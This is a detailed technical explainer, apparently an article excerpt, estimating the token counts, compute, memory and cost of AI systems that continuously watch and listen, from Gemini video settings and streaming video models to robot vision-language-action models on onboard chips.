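A model receives video as a series of still frames, and the developer decides how many to use. According to Google's *Video understanding* page, Gemini models take one frame per second by default, which may miss detail in fast action. Developers can choose another rate.

A vision encoder, a neural network whose output goes to the language model, then cuts each frame into small square patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and usually merges neighbouring patches. Each merged group becomes one token, which the language model processes much as it does a fragment of a word.

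The size of the image determines how many tokens come out. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule for still images. An image of up to 384 pixels on each side counts as 258 tokens. Google divides a larger one into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels and counts 258 tokens for each tile, so one token covers a square about 48 pixels wide. The token rate for a set of cameras is then:

tokens per second = cameras × frames per second × tiles per frame × tokens per tile

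A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs six tiles, three across and two down, or 1,548 tokens. A camera recording 30 such frames a second would produce about 46,000 tokens a second.

Google does not apply this rule to video in its current models. Google's *Media resolution* sets a maximum number of tokens per frame for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, whatever the size of the original:

| Gemini 3 and 4 setting | Tokens per still image | Tokens per video frame |
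|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,120 | 70 |
| Low | 280 | 70 |
| Medium | 560 | 70 |
| High | 1,120 | 280 |
| Ultra high | 2,240 | not available |

Under a maximum like this, a sharper camera adds no tokens. The encoder spreads the same number over more pixels and loses fine detail. Google considers 70 tokens per frame enough for most tasks that involve recognising or describing actions, and recommends 280 only for reading dense text or spotting small details. Other Google pages still list the older figures of 66 and 258, so a published estimate may rest on either set. The older 258 is close to today's high setting.

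### Sound and touch

Sound takes few tokens. Gemini 3 and 4 use 25 per second at every setting, and Google's older figure is 32. At the newer rate, sixteen hours of listening comes to 1.44 million tokens. But Gemini combines the sound into a single channel, which discards the differences between what each ear hears that help people tell where a noise comes from. A robot that had to locate a speaker by sound would need at least two channels, or about 50 tokens per second if each used 25.

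Google gives no token rate for touch, so mithils3 treats touch as video. Digit 360, a robot fingertip from Meta and the sensor company GelSight, has a camera inside that photographs how its soft surface deforms. Each image has about 8 million pixels, equivalent to about 14 tiles. Ten fingertips at 30 frames a second would give:

10 × 30 × 14 × 258 ≈ 1.1 million tokens per second

mithils3 adds high-resolution vision, joint positions, forces and balance to this, and estimates a total of about 3 million tokens a second for a humanoid robot. The touch figure is best treated as an upper limit, because it counts every fingertip at full resolution even when the hand is empty. At Gemini's default of 70 tokens per video frame, the same ten fingertips would produce 21,000 tokens a second, about a fiftieth as many. No evidence yet shows which figure is closer to what a robot needs to handle a slippery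 glass.

### A day of seeing at two extremes

The low setting is Gemini's older video rate, with one camera, one frame a second and 258 tokens per frame. For the high setting, mithils3 represents each eye as an 8K camera, which records 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, running at 60 frames a second. An 8K frame takes ten tiles across and six down:

60 tiles × 258 tokens × 60 frames per second × 2 cameras ≈ 1.86 million tokens per second

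The high setting uses 60 times as many frames, 60 times as many tiles and twice as many cameras, which multiply to give the factor of 7,200.

At two operations per active parameter, a small model with 3 billion active parameters needs 6 billion operations per token, and a large one with 32 billion, about the size of Kimi K2.6, needs 64 billion. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists input at $0.25 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and, from 1 December 2026, $4.00 for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The list does not give the models' sizes, so these prices represent a cheap model and an expensive one and do not correspond exactly to the two sizes above.

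| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 258 | 1.86 million |
| Tokens in a 16-hour day | 14.9 million | 107 billion |
| Small model (FLOP/s) | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Large model (FLOP/s) | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cost per day at $0.25 per million tokens | $3.70 | $27,000 |
| Cost per day at $4.00 per million tokens | $59 | $428,000 |

Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the low setting, the small model needs about 1/650 of that and the large model about 1/60. At the high setting, the small model needs 11 times the estimate and the large model 120 times. The large model would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at one 8K frame per second, and the small model at about eleven. Carlsmith's full range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers most of the gap between the low and high settings, so it doesn't rule out either one.

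A chip in the GB300 rack is rated at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At 65% of its rated speed, which Epoch AI found typical, it performs 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip could serve about 4,200 low-setting observers running the small model. One high-setting observer running the large model would need 18 chips.

These counts leave out the vision encoder and attention to earlier tokens. Attention would add far more at the high setting. One pair of 8K frames produces about 31,000 tokens. At roughly that number, attention requires as much computation as the weights in the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, so that model would reach this point within a sixtieth of a second of video.

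The dollar figures include memory, idle capacity and the provider's profit as well as arithmetic. They also assume that Google charges for each token once, but for the live version of Gemini 3.8, Google Cloud charges again for everything in the session's context window, up to a configured limit, each time the user speaks and the model responds. After ten minutes at 258 tokens a second, the window would hold about 155,000 video tokens. At the live video price of $1.00 per million, those tokens alone would add about 15 cents to each further exchange.

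### Whether a machine needs the high setting

mithils3 calls the 8K assumption generous to the machines, because an 8K frame has 33 million pixels and each retina has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells. Most of those cells are rods, however, which people use mainly in dim light. Measured in bits, the comparison goes the other way. Uncompressed 8K video at 60 frames a second carries about 48 × 10⁹ bits a second, around 30 times what the cones of one eye can transmit. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so 30 overstates the difference, but it does not suggest that an 8K camera falls short of the eye.

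People also see sharply only within a few degrees of the centre of their gaze. Zheng and Meister explain that the whole scene feels sharp because people can look at any part of it at will, an illusion psychologists call subjective inflation. A reader can test how narrow sharp vision is by staring at one letter of a sentence and counting the legible letters on either side.

A machine could exploit the same trick. Suppose that an 8K camera covers 100 degrees of view, so that one tile covers about ten degrees, which is wider than the region people see sharply. For each image, the system processes one tile at full detail and a version of the whole view shrunk to a single tile, for a total of 516 tokens. With two cameras and ten images a second, about the pace at which people can recognise pictures, it would process:

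516 × 10 × 2 = 10,320 tokens per second

This hypothetical design uses 1/180 as many tokens as the high setting and 40 times as many as the low one. The large model would need 6.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about two-thirds of Carlsmith's figure, and the small one 6 × 10¹³. The camera would still record the full picture, so the system could go back to a part it had skipped. Choosing the right tile is difficult because the choice depends on what the coarse view shows.

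A machine can also process less data when a scene barely changes. At 60 frames a second, consecutive images of a quiet room are almost identical, but the high setting processes each one in full. Processing only the tiles that changed would remove most of that computation for a camera fixed to a wall. Glasses and robots benefit less because their cameras move, and a turn of the head changes nearly every pixel.

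A model can skip much more when the video is recorded. In Gemini's agentic mode, the model reads a transcript and loads only the frames and sound it needs to answer a question. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos, with about 7% higher quality. In its example, an hour-long lecture takes about 108,000 tokens instead of about 1.08 million. A machine that has to react to events as they happen cannot wait for a question before deciding what to watch. It could still use this method to search its own recordings later, for example when someone asks where they left their keys.

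Tesla's cars, which mithils3 discusses, are a counterexample to the high setting. One generation of the company's driver-assistance hardware uses eight cameras of about 1.2 megapixels each, which together capture about a seventh as many pixels as a pair of 8K frames. Each image would fill four of Gemini's tiles, so eight cameras running at 36 frames a second, the rate of Tesla's newer cameras, would produce about 297,000 tokens a second, roughly a sixth of the high setting. Tesla doesn't need to use Gemini's tiles, though, and a network built only for driving could compress the images much further.

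mithils3 replies that this economy is peculiar to driving. Tesla trained its system on billions of miles of video from its own cars, for a single task, on roads that engineers designed to be easy to read. Homes offer no such help. When the robotics company Figure prepared its humanoid for household work, the new version, Figure 03, had cameras with twice the frame rate, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider view, as well as new cameras in its palms.

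The reply supports richer sensing than one frame a second, which is too little for a machine that has to catch a falling cup, but it doesn't support anything close to the high setting. Doubling the frame rate and widening the view by 60% at the same sharpness would multiply the pixels by roughly three to five, not counting the palm cameras. The 8K assumption gets its 60 tiles per frame from greater sharpness, which is not among the changes mithils3 lists. Shorter delay requires faster processing but may not require more tokens.

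The way Google's current models handle video is the most direct evidence against the high setting. At Gemini's default of 70 tokens per frame, the two cameras' combined 120 frames a second would produce 8,400 tokens a second, 1/221 of mithils3's figure. At 280 tokens per frame, they would produce 33,600. Even if a developer sent every frame as a separate still image at the ultra-high setting, they would produce about 269,000, a seventh of the estimate. These settings lose detail that a person could recover by moving their eyes. Google also developed them for people asking questions about videos, so they have not yet been shown to be adequate for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

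### Changing the resolution as the scene changes

A model that processes video at a fixed resolution wastes tokens when nothing is happening and may have too few when something is. *Fully Open Video MLLM for Efficient and Generalist Video Understanding* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoChat3, a 4-billion-parameter model that adjusts its resolution as it processes a video, with two separate methods to save computation.

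The first reduction is in the vision encoder, which processes four consecutive frames together so that it can merge content they share. It combines each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches and then combines the four frames, and each step cuts the number of tokens by a factor of four. If the patches are 14 pixels square, a common size, a frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches and ends up as an average of 16 tokens. The encoder still has to process every patch before merging, so the sixteenfold reduction applies only to the language model.

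The second saving comes from the model's own judgement of what it has just seen. After each short window of video, it produces a token for one of three states:

- **Silence** means that the window contained nothing relevant to the task. The model says nothing and takes the next window at low resolution, up to 224 × 224 pixels per frame.
- **Standby** means that something relevant may be happening, but the model cannot yet be sure. It still says nothing, but takes the next window at up to 448 × 448 pixels.
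- **Response** means that the model has enough evidence. It answers and returns to low resolution.

Li and colleagues compare this to watching football. A viewer follows midfield passing casually and concentrates when an attacker approaches the goal. The model would likewise monitor routine play at low resolution, switch to Standby as players rush forward, and use the sharper images to see whether the ball goes in.

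High resolution has four times as many pixels, so it produces four times as many tokens. The saving therefore depends on how often the model switches to it:

| Share of windows at high resolution | Tokens compared with always using high resolution |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 63% |
| All | 100% |

This saving also reduces the encoder's work, because fewer patches enter it. With 14-pixel patches and a tenth of the windows at high resolution, VideoChat3 would average about 21 tokens per frame. At ten frames a second, it would process about 210 tokens a second, fewer than the 258 that Gemini's older setting used for a single frame. Processing those tokens with its 4 billion parameters would take about 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, not counting attention and the encoder.

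Li and colleagues report that VideoChat3 beat open models of similar size, including Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, and ran faster. The comparison covers the whole system, including its new training data, so it doesn't show how much computation adaptive resolution saves by itself. The table's figures come from simple arithmetic, and the share of windows that need a closer look will vary greatly between a night watchman's camera and a cook's camera glasses.

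The method has two weaknesses for a machine that must handle any situation. A thin cable on the floor may be invisible at 224 by 224 pixels and so never trigger Standby. And because the sharper images begin only with the next window, a brief event can end before the model receives them. People miss things in much the same way. Zheng and Meister cite research on inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice obvious objects while concentrating on something else.

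## The cost of watching and listening without a break

A camera's settings determine how many tokens arrive each second. The computation each token then requires depends on how long the system keeps it and how often the system checks whether it should speak.

### What happens in one second

Wang and colleagues illustrate the task with a camera at the entrance of Beijing Zoo. While the gate is closed, a user asks what is happening, and later a keeper walks up and unlocks it. An offline model would answer only after the recording ended, and a streaming model might not register the keeper until it finished its reply. MOSS-Video-Preview, a real-time model, processes a frame every second, even while it generates text, so it can mention the keeper at once.

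For each new second of video, such a system goes through up to five steps:

1. A vision encoder turns the new frame into tokens.
2. The language model processes those tokens (prefill) and adds their keys and values to the KV cache.
3. The model outputs either a marker for silence or the start of a reply, depending on whether the probability of silence passes a threshold.
4. If it replies, it produces a few dozen tokens before the next frame arrives. The training examples for MOSS-Video-Preview allow 20 to 60.
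5. The system deletes or compresses the oldest part of the cache.

The encoder's share of the work can be large. The encoder in MOSS-Video-Preview has about 840 million parameters and cuts each frame into about 1,600 patches. At two operations per parameter for each patch, one frame takes 2.7 × 10¹² operations, not counting attention. A language model with 8 billion parameters could read about 170 tokens with that many operations. At Gemini's default of 70 tokens per frame, an encoder of this size would use more than twice as much computation as the language model.

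Most current models put image tokens into the same sequence as the text, so every image token passes through the whole network. MOSS-Video-Preview gives each frame a single position in the text and stores the image data separately. The text tokens draw on that data in only 8 of the model's 40 layers. With 256 frames on an NVIDIA H200 chip, it produced its first word about five times faster than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model of the usual design, and later words 2.7 times faster. Wang and colleagues say the comparison was not standardised, and their model was less accurate overall. They also did not test how well it understands live events. They argue that accuracy alone would be a misleading test, because a model can raise its score by waiting until an event is long over.

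*Foresight* combines watching and answering in an unmodified model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by running two copies that share one cache. One copy only adds new frames to the cache. The other reads a snapshot of it from time to time, checks whether the awaited event has happened, and sets when to check again and how many frames to take in until then. Most checks take little computation because the system compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word instead of writing out an answer.

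These plans are reliable only a few seconds ahead. *Foresight* stopped videos shortly before an event and asked models to anticipate it. The models closed about three-quarters of the gap between guessing blind and seeing the event when the video stopped two seconds before it, but only about a tenth when it stopped thirty seconds before. A system that must not miss things therefore has to check every few seconds, even in a quiet room.

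Without a shared cache, each of those checks would re-read the video from the start. A five-minute video with a check every four seconds would need 75 readings, each covering half the video on average, or about 38 times the work of reading it once. In *Foresight*'s cost model, the factor is about 40. Doubling the length of the video would quadruple the work.

### Why memory is the difficulty

At 258 tokens a second, ten hours of video come to 258 × 36,000, or about 9.3 million tokens. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *StreamingEval*, calculate the memory that each one occupies:

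bytes per token = E × b + 2 × L × K × b

E is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token, L is the number of layers, K is the length of the key stored in each layer, and b is the number of bytes per number. Each layer also stores a value of the same length as the key.

A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, an E of 4,096 and a K of 1,024, and stores each number in two bytes. Each token therefore takes 139 kilobytes, and ten hours take 1.3 terabytes, about ten times the memory of the Jetson T5000 robot computer. Attention also takes more computation as the day goes on. With 32 attention heads, each new token in the tenth hour would need about 300 times as many operations for attention as for the weights. Following one camera would then take 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, up from 4 × 10¹² at the start of the day.

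### Keeping a window of recent video

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which keeps the last minute or two of video and deletes the rest. In a model built only from attention layers, the system can delete the keys and values of each old token separately. Some newer models, including Qwen3.5, also have recurrent layers, which blend all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary called a state. The state saves memory, but the system cannot simply delete one frame from it.

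In *Spool*, Ning, Chabra and Balakrishnan (2026) measured how long this takes, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on an NVIDIA A100 chip with a window of 128 frames. Adding new video normally took 0.215 seconds. When the window was full, the model had to drop the oldest video and re-read everything that remained, which took 6.288 seconds. A conventional system does this every time the full window moves forward.

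Their system, Spool, avoids the re-reading by storing what each frame did to the state. Every update in these layers multiplies the old state by some A and then adds some B. In a simplified version with single numbers, three frames might each halve the state and then add 4, 2 and 6 respectively. Starting from 0, the state becomes 4, then 4, then 8. To forget the first frame, the system starts from 0 and applies only the other two updates, which gives 2 and then 7. Those two updates also combine into one, "divide by four and add 7". Spool stores such combinations in advance, so it can rebuild a long window in a few steps.

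Ning and colleagues compared Spool with two ways of running the same models in vLLM-Omni, a widely available program for serving AI models. In the live test, video arrived at normal speed, and the server dropped any question that came while it was busy. Dropped questions counted as wrong answers. The waiting times below are for the 9-billion-parameter model on the PhoStream benchmark, while the accuracy figures are averages over several models and four benchmarks.

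| Method | Wait for first word (95% of answers were faster) | Accuracy, live | Accuracy, no time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the window when a question arrives | 31.5 s | 45.4% | 53.7% |
| Read ahead, and drop half the window when it fills | 12.2 s | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Spool | 0.34 s | 52.8% | 54.4% |

Without time pressure the methods were almost equally accurate, so Spool's live advantage came from answering on time. Nearly all of that advantage came from one benchmark, Beyond3D, whose questions are about objects that have moved out of view. On the other three, Spool scored between 2.5 points below and 3.6 points above the better alternative. Deleting a frame also does not fully remove its influence, because later layers have already used it in what they stored about the frames after it. The resulting error stayed small and did not build up as the window moved.

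Spool saves time by using more memory, which limits how many cameras one chip can follow. With Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, adding one frame took about 79 milliseconds on an A100, fast enough for a dozen cameras at one frame a second. But the model and a single stream took up about 37.6 of the chip's 40 gigabytes, including 8.6 for Spool's stored updates, and a second camera would need its own stored updates.

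### Replacing old video with notes

A model with only a sliding window cannot answer a question about something that happened an hour ago. *Thinking in Streaming Video* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a written record. Its system, ThinkStream, uses a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in two frames a second. For each new piece of video, the model writes a short note about what has changed and what it might mean, then either answers or outputs a marker for silence. ThinkStream deletes images after 20 seconds but keeps the notes.

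Accuracy on questions about earlier parts of a video was 41.8% without notes and 52.3% with up to 20 tokens of notes per second. The notes raised the processing time per step from 130 to 380 milliseconds, still within the half-second between frames. Raising the limit to 30 tokens increased the time to 505 milliseconds, slightly too long, and accuracy only to 52.6%. The unmodified model, with no deletion and slower software, needed between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds for each second of video.

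Keeping the images for longer than 20 seconds did not help. Accuracy on the same questions was 46.7% with a 5-second window, 52.3% with 20 seconds and 51.6% with 30. The content of the notes mattered more. With plain captions as its memory, Liu and colleagues' model averaged 48.7% across three sets of questions, lower than the 56.9% it scored with no memory. Notes containing reasoning raised the average to 60.5%, and further training that rewarded correct answers given at the right moment raised it to 64.8%.

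The design by Liu and colleagues never deletes a note, so the context keeps growing, although they describe its length as stable. At 20 tokens a second, ten hours of notes come to 720,000 tokens, about a thirteenth as many as the video. In the cache of the 8-billion-parameter model above, they would still fill 100 gigabytes. As plain text they would take only a few megabytes, so a system could move old notes to ordinary storage and search them when someone asks.

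The notes come to about 1.15 million tokens over a sixteen-hour day, 72 times what a chatbot writes in reply to twenty average requests. The model generates all of these tokens in decode, the stage limited by memory speed, and the user never sees most of them.

### Performance on a fixed memory budget

Tang, Qian and colleagues compared 12 models under similar memory limits on one RTX 4090 graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Six were general video models designed for finished recordings. The researchers gave each of these half a gigabyte for past video and deleted the oldest first. The other six were designed for streaming and kept their own memory methods, which used between 0.32 and 0.66 gigabytes. These limits apply only to stored video, not to the models' weights. The table lists some of the models with their accuracy on OVO-Bench, a test on which people score about 93%.

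| Model | Designed for | Most frames per second | Wait for first word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Recordings | 8 | 0.20 s | 58.0% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | Recordings | 6 | 0.18 s | 57.0% |
| StreamForest-7B | Streaming | 4 | 0.98 s | 55.6% |
| TimeChat-Online-7B | Streaming | 7 | 0.62 s | 45.7% |
| VideoChatOnline-4B | Streaming | 0.14 | 0.18 s | 40.4% |
| Flash-VStream-7B | Streaming | 8 | 0.12 s | 33.2% |

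The general models were mostly more accurate, even with the crudest possible memory. VideoChatOnline could not keep up with even one frame a second. Tang, Qian and colleagues attribute this to the complicated way it updates its memory, so a more elaborate memory can take more time than it saves.

Raising Qwen3-VL's memory budget from 0.1 to 1.5 gigabytes increased its overall accuracy only from 53.8% to 59.0%, and its accuracy on questions about earlier events only from 50.9% to 52.5%. The gains were probably small because all of these budgets are tiny. At 258 tokens a second, the typical model above can store 14 seconds of video in half a gigabyte and 42 seconds in 1.5 gigabytes. The test therefore doesn't measure how much storing an hour of video would help.

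### How many chips each user needs

*Foresight* measured the real-time factors of existing streaming systems on 143 hours of video, running one stream at a time on NVIDIA's GH200 data-centre chip. The last two columns below roughly convert those factors into hardware needs. A "user" is someone whose device is sending video at that moment.

| System | Real-time factor | Users per chip | Chips per 1,000 users |
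|---|---|---|---|
| StreamAgent, vision-only model | 2.70 | 0.37 | 2,700 |
| StreamAgent, model that also handles sound | 2.13 | 0.47 | 2,130 |
| StreamAgent, stripped down | 0.58 | 1.7 | 580 |
| QueryStream, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.084 | 12 | 84 |
| QueryStream, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.053 | 19 | 53 |

In an hour, the slower of the two full versions of StreamAgent would process only 22 minutes of video. Extra chips would help only if its captioning, planning and checking could run at the same time.

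The stripped-down version skips the planning and checking. It writes captions and then answers at moments that the researchers took from the test's answer key, so nobody could deploy it as it stands. Its factor of 0.58 leaves out the work of deciding when to speak, which is much of what an always-on assistant has to do.

QueryStream needs far less computation because it compares incoming video with the user's question and responds when the match is close. But it responded 2.75 times for every real event, and most of those responses were wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines timing and correctness, QueryStream scored 6.7, StreamAgent 5.0 and the *Foresight* system 23.0. *Foresight* describes its speed as close to real time. A full test run took about 150 chip-hours, including scoring. If that run covered the same 143 hours of video, the system needs roughly one GH200 per user.

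These figures are probably too high for a commercial service, which would process many streams together. ThinkStream's software generated 154 tokens a second for one stream and 767 for eight at once, a fivefold gain on the same chip. Processing streams together would not let a system like StreamAgent keep up, though, because the steps for each user would still take longer than the video.

Even so, the measurements are a useful check on estimates that only count operations. Counting operations suggests that one chip in a GB300 rack could serve about 4,200 people at 258 tokens a second with a 3-billion-parameter model. QueryStream, the least demanding system measured, could serve 19 on a GH200. The GH200 is an older chip and QueryStream's model is larger, but those differences explain perhaps a factor of ten in the more than 200-fold gap. Much of the rest probably comes from running only one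 stream at a time and from work that the operation count leaves out, such as decoding the video, running the vision encoder and waiting for memory.

### Always-on devices for the home

OpenAI has been developing a consumer device with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that they had not yet worked out how to pay for the computing power a mass-market device would need. A person close to Ive told the newspaper that OpenAI was already struggling to get enough computing power for ChatGPT.

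Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since described what he wants from such a device in an interview reported in Antena 3's *OpenAI construiește o nouă „casă” pentru AI*. He said much of his life happens away from a computer, where an assistant cannot follow a conversation or know to keep a secret two people have just shared when a third walks into the room. To notice the third person, a device would have to process sound or images from the room continuously, even when no one had asked it anything.

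At Google's cheapest listed rate, sixteen hours of video at 258 tokens a second cost $3.70. Entrevue's *After the iPhone, Jony Ive Prepares a Screenless AI* gives an unconfirmed price of $300 to $400 for OpenAI's device, so the video alone would cost as much as the hardware within about three and a half months. At Gemini's current default of 70 tokens a second, the video would cost about $1 a day. OpenAI's own costs would be lower than Google's retail prices, but these estimates assume a cheap model and a single charge for each token.

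The device has not gone on sale. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that it would be a speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*). It is expected to launch in 2027 (Kanchwala, *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*). Sen, in *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device*, writes that OpenAI was moving production to Foxconn to speed up the launch. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging that it had misused trade secrets to develop the device, and OpenAI rejected the claim in September. The specifications could still change because of the case, according to Sen.

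Meta is also entering this market. According to Entrevue, it planned to release the Muse Charm, a pocket device with a screen and a camera, before the 2026 holidays.

It is still unclear where the computing for these products will happen. Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone, expects OpenAI to make a simple companion device that collects sound, images and location and passes them to a phone. He suggests the data would then go to AI agents in the cloud or in an app. He thinks OpenAI needs its own hardware because Apple's privacy rules block its access to this information. Altman disputes that explanation and says AI needs a new kind of device. GSMinfo's *«Батько iPod» пояснив, навіщо OpenAI разом із Джоні Айвом створює гаджет* cites unnamed analysts who expect OpenAI to move some of ChatGPT's work from its servers to users' own devices, since a modern phone or laptop can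 handle many simple tasks. Continuous video is harder to handle this way. ThinkStream's model is small enough for a phone's memory, but it would have to run all day on a battery.

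## The computers inside robots and cars

Like a pocket device, a robot has limited battery power, but it has less time to compute each response. A one-second delay makes a home speaker's user wait, but it stops a robot arm mid-reach, and the object it was reaching for may have moved.

### How a robot turns images into movement

Many of the most capable robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A well-documented example is π0.5, from the US company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters joined to an "action expert" with 300 million. The robot repeats the same steps for as long as it works:

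1. Three cameras, one facing forward and one on each wrist, take new images, and the robot reads the positions of its joints.
2. The larger network processes the images, the joint positions and the current subtask, such as "pick up the plate".
3. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes into a chunk of 50 movements.
4. Simple controllers move the joints towards these targets, 50 per second.
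5. Before the chunk runs out, the robot takes new images and starts again.

Less often, the same model looks through all four of the robot's cameras and writes the next subtask.

The robot moves more often than it responds to new images. With the company's previous model, *π0* (2024), a robot making 50 movements a second carried out 25 before computing the next chunk of movements, so it responded to new images only twice a second. Computing a chunk took 73 milliseconds on an RTX 4090.

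The arithmetic for π0.5 is modest. Suppose each image is 224 pixels square and becomes 256 tokens, one per patch:

reading three images: 768 tokens × 4 × 10⁹ operations ≈ 3.1 × 10¹²

refining the movements: 50 tokens × 10 passes × 6 × 10⁸ operations = 3 × 10¹¹

At two chunks a second, this comes to about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly 1/75 of the Jetson T5000's dense 8-bit rating. This estimate excludes attention and the image encoder. Processing the images takes about ten times as much arithmetic as computing the movements.

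### Why robots pair a slow model with a fast one

A large model handles unfamiliar objects better than a small one, but it is too slow to control a robot's fingers. Figure's *Helix* describes how the company's humanoid robots use two models for this reason. One, with 7 billion parameters, analyzes the scene seven to nine times a second and summarizes what matters for the task in a single list of numbers. The other, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with new images and sets the positions of the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

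Each model runs on its own chip inside the robot without pausing for the other, so the small model always works from slightly old guidance. Figure trained it with the same lag it would have on the real robot.

If we again assume 256 tokens per image and one image per step, running the large model 200 times a second would take 7.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, more than the T5000's 8-bit rating of 5.2 × 10¹⁴. Running it eight times a second takes 2.9 × 10¹³, and the small model adds only 8 × 10¹². Together, the two models need about a twentieth as much computation as the large model alone would need at 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an added third layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

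The split loses little because the two kinds of decision go out of date at different speeds. *Hi Robot* (2025) argues that the slower planner can run less often because quick changes in the surroundings affect it less. "Pick up the plate" remains the right instruction for several seconds, while the grip on the plate may need correcting within a fraction of a second.

Newer designs extend this approach. *Hierarchical Reasoning Action Head for Tiny Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sends image tokens, the largest input, only to the slow part, so processing them once serves several fast updates. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner can use extra computation before selecting the next subtask, so the amount a robot needs varies from moment to moment.

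### Predicting video before acting

World action models need more computation. They generate a video of what is about to happen and work out the robot's movements along with it. The best-known example is NVIDIA's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that such a model refines its prediction repeatedly, so one action can take several passes through the whole network. DreamZero needed two GB200 data-centre chips, which together have around twenty times the computing power of a Jetson Thor, to make about seven predictions a second.

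A model that has learned from web video how objects move is attractive because it can attempt tasks and control robots it has never trained on.

Some developers use video prediction in training but not while the robot is working. The humanoid model *ω-0* (2026) can predict future images, but real-time control doesn't require that branch. One pass takes about 0.14 seconds and plans 25 movements. The robot carries out eight of them, and then the model plans again from new images. If this approach works as well as DreamZero's, much of the computation for video prediction would happen in a single training run instead of while the robot is working. Nobody has yet published a direct comparison of the two on the same tasks.

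### The Microsoft and Berkeley measurements

In *Offload or Overload* (2026), Pohland, Foukas and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, ran the main kinds of robot software on chips of different sizes. They used three robots: Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with an arm; TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled robot without one; and a pair of fixed SO-101 arms costing about $300 each.

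| Software | Test | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| VLMaps | Build a searchable 3D map while crossing a lab | TurtleBot 4 |
| GraphEQA | Find out whether the lab door is open | Stretch 3 |
| RTAB-Map and nvblox | Turn a corner and avoid an obstacle missing from the map | TurtleBot 4 |
| π0.5 | Pass a roll of tape between two arms and put it in a box within 70 seconds | SO-101 arms |
| DreamZero | Grab a frying pan | None (recorded video) |

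The onboard chips were NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, the Jetson Orin AGX with 32 and the Jetson Thor with 128. The team compared them with a data-centre A100 used over a fast connection, and ran each task twenty times.

Some chips had too little memory. The navigation software needed about 2 gigabytes and DreamZero more than 120. The operating system and everything else except DreamZero together needed at least 50 gigabytes, more than the Orin AGX has. Loading each model only when the robot needs it would take many seconds at every switch between models.

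| Measurement | A100 | Jetson Thor | Jetson Orin AGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to map 30 seconds of video | baseline | 59% longer | 383% longer |
| Time to answer the door question | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s |
| Time for π0.5 to compute a chunk | 60 ms | 144 ms | 440 ms |
| Successful tape handovers | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Duration of a successful handover | 34 s | 34 s | 42 s |
| Obstacle avoided | 100% | 100% | 100% |
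| Time for one DreamZero prediction | 6.2 s | 19.3 s | does not fit |

The study gives the 383% figure for mapping and planning together, but it comes from building the map. Answering a question with the map took only 64% longer on the Orin AGX than on the A100. Slow map-building matters most where people keep moving things.

In the handover task, the Thor took more than twice as long as the A100 to compute each chunk, yet it succeeded just as often and finished just as fast. On the Orin AGX, success fell by 50 percentage points because the arms ran out of movements before the next chunk arrived. They jerked and stopped, and an error of a few centimetres was enough to drop the tape. The chip has to deliver each chunk before the movements run out, but for a given model, delivering it even sooner brings no benefit. This limits how much computation a robot can use, unless its developer moves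 to a larger model or one that processes new images more often.

For navigation, the longest delay mattered more than the average one. The small Orin Nano updated its map about as quickly on average as the other computers, but some updates took up to half a second, and the robot avoided the obstacle in only 70% of runs.

DreamZero was far too slow on either chip. In Chiam and colleagues' tests, each prediction provides 1.6 seconds of movement. At that rate, the A100 would take about 4 times as long to compute a movement as the robot takes to perform it, and the Thor about 12 times as long.

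As with the always-on video systems, the operation count for π0.5 is far too low. At two chunks a second, 144 milliseconds per chunk keeps the Thor busy 29% of the time, about 22 times the share calculated from the operation count. Some of that gap comes from the omitted encoder and attention, and much of the rest is probably inefficiency that better software could remove. 机器之心's *让VLA真正跑上机器人* (July 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, described software from Peking University that raised the control frequency of such models on a Jetson Orin 8.66 times. A gain of that size on the Microsoft team's set-up would cut the Orin AGX's 440 milliseconds to about 50, faster than their A100. The starting points may differ, but the 30% success rate should not be taken as a fixed property of the chip.

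### What onboard computing costs in battery life

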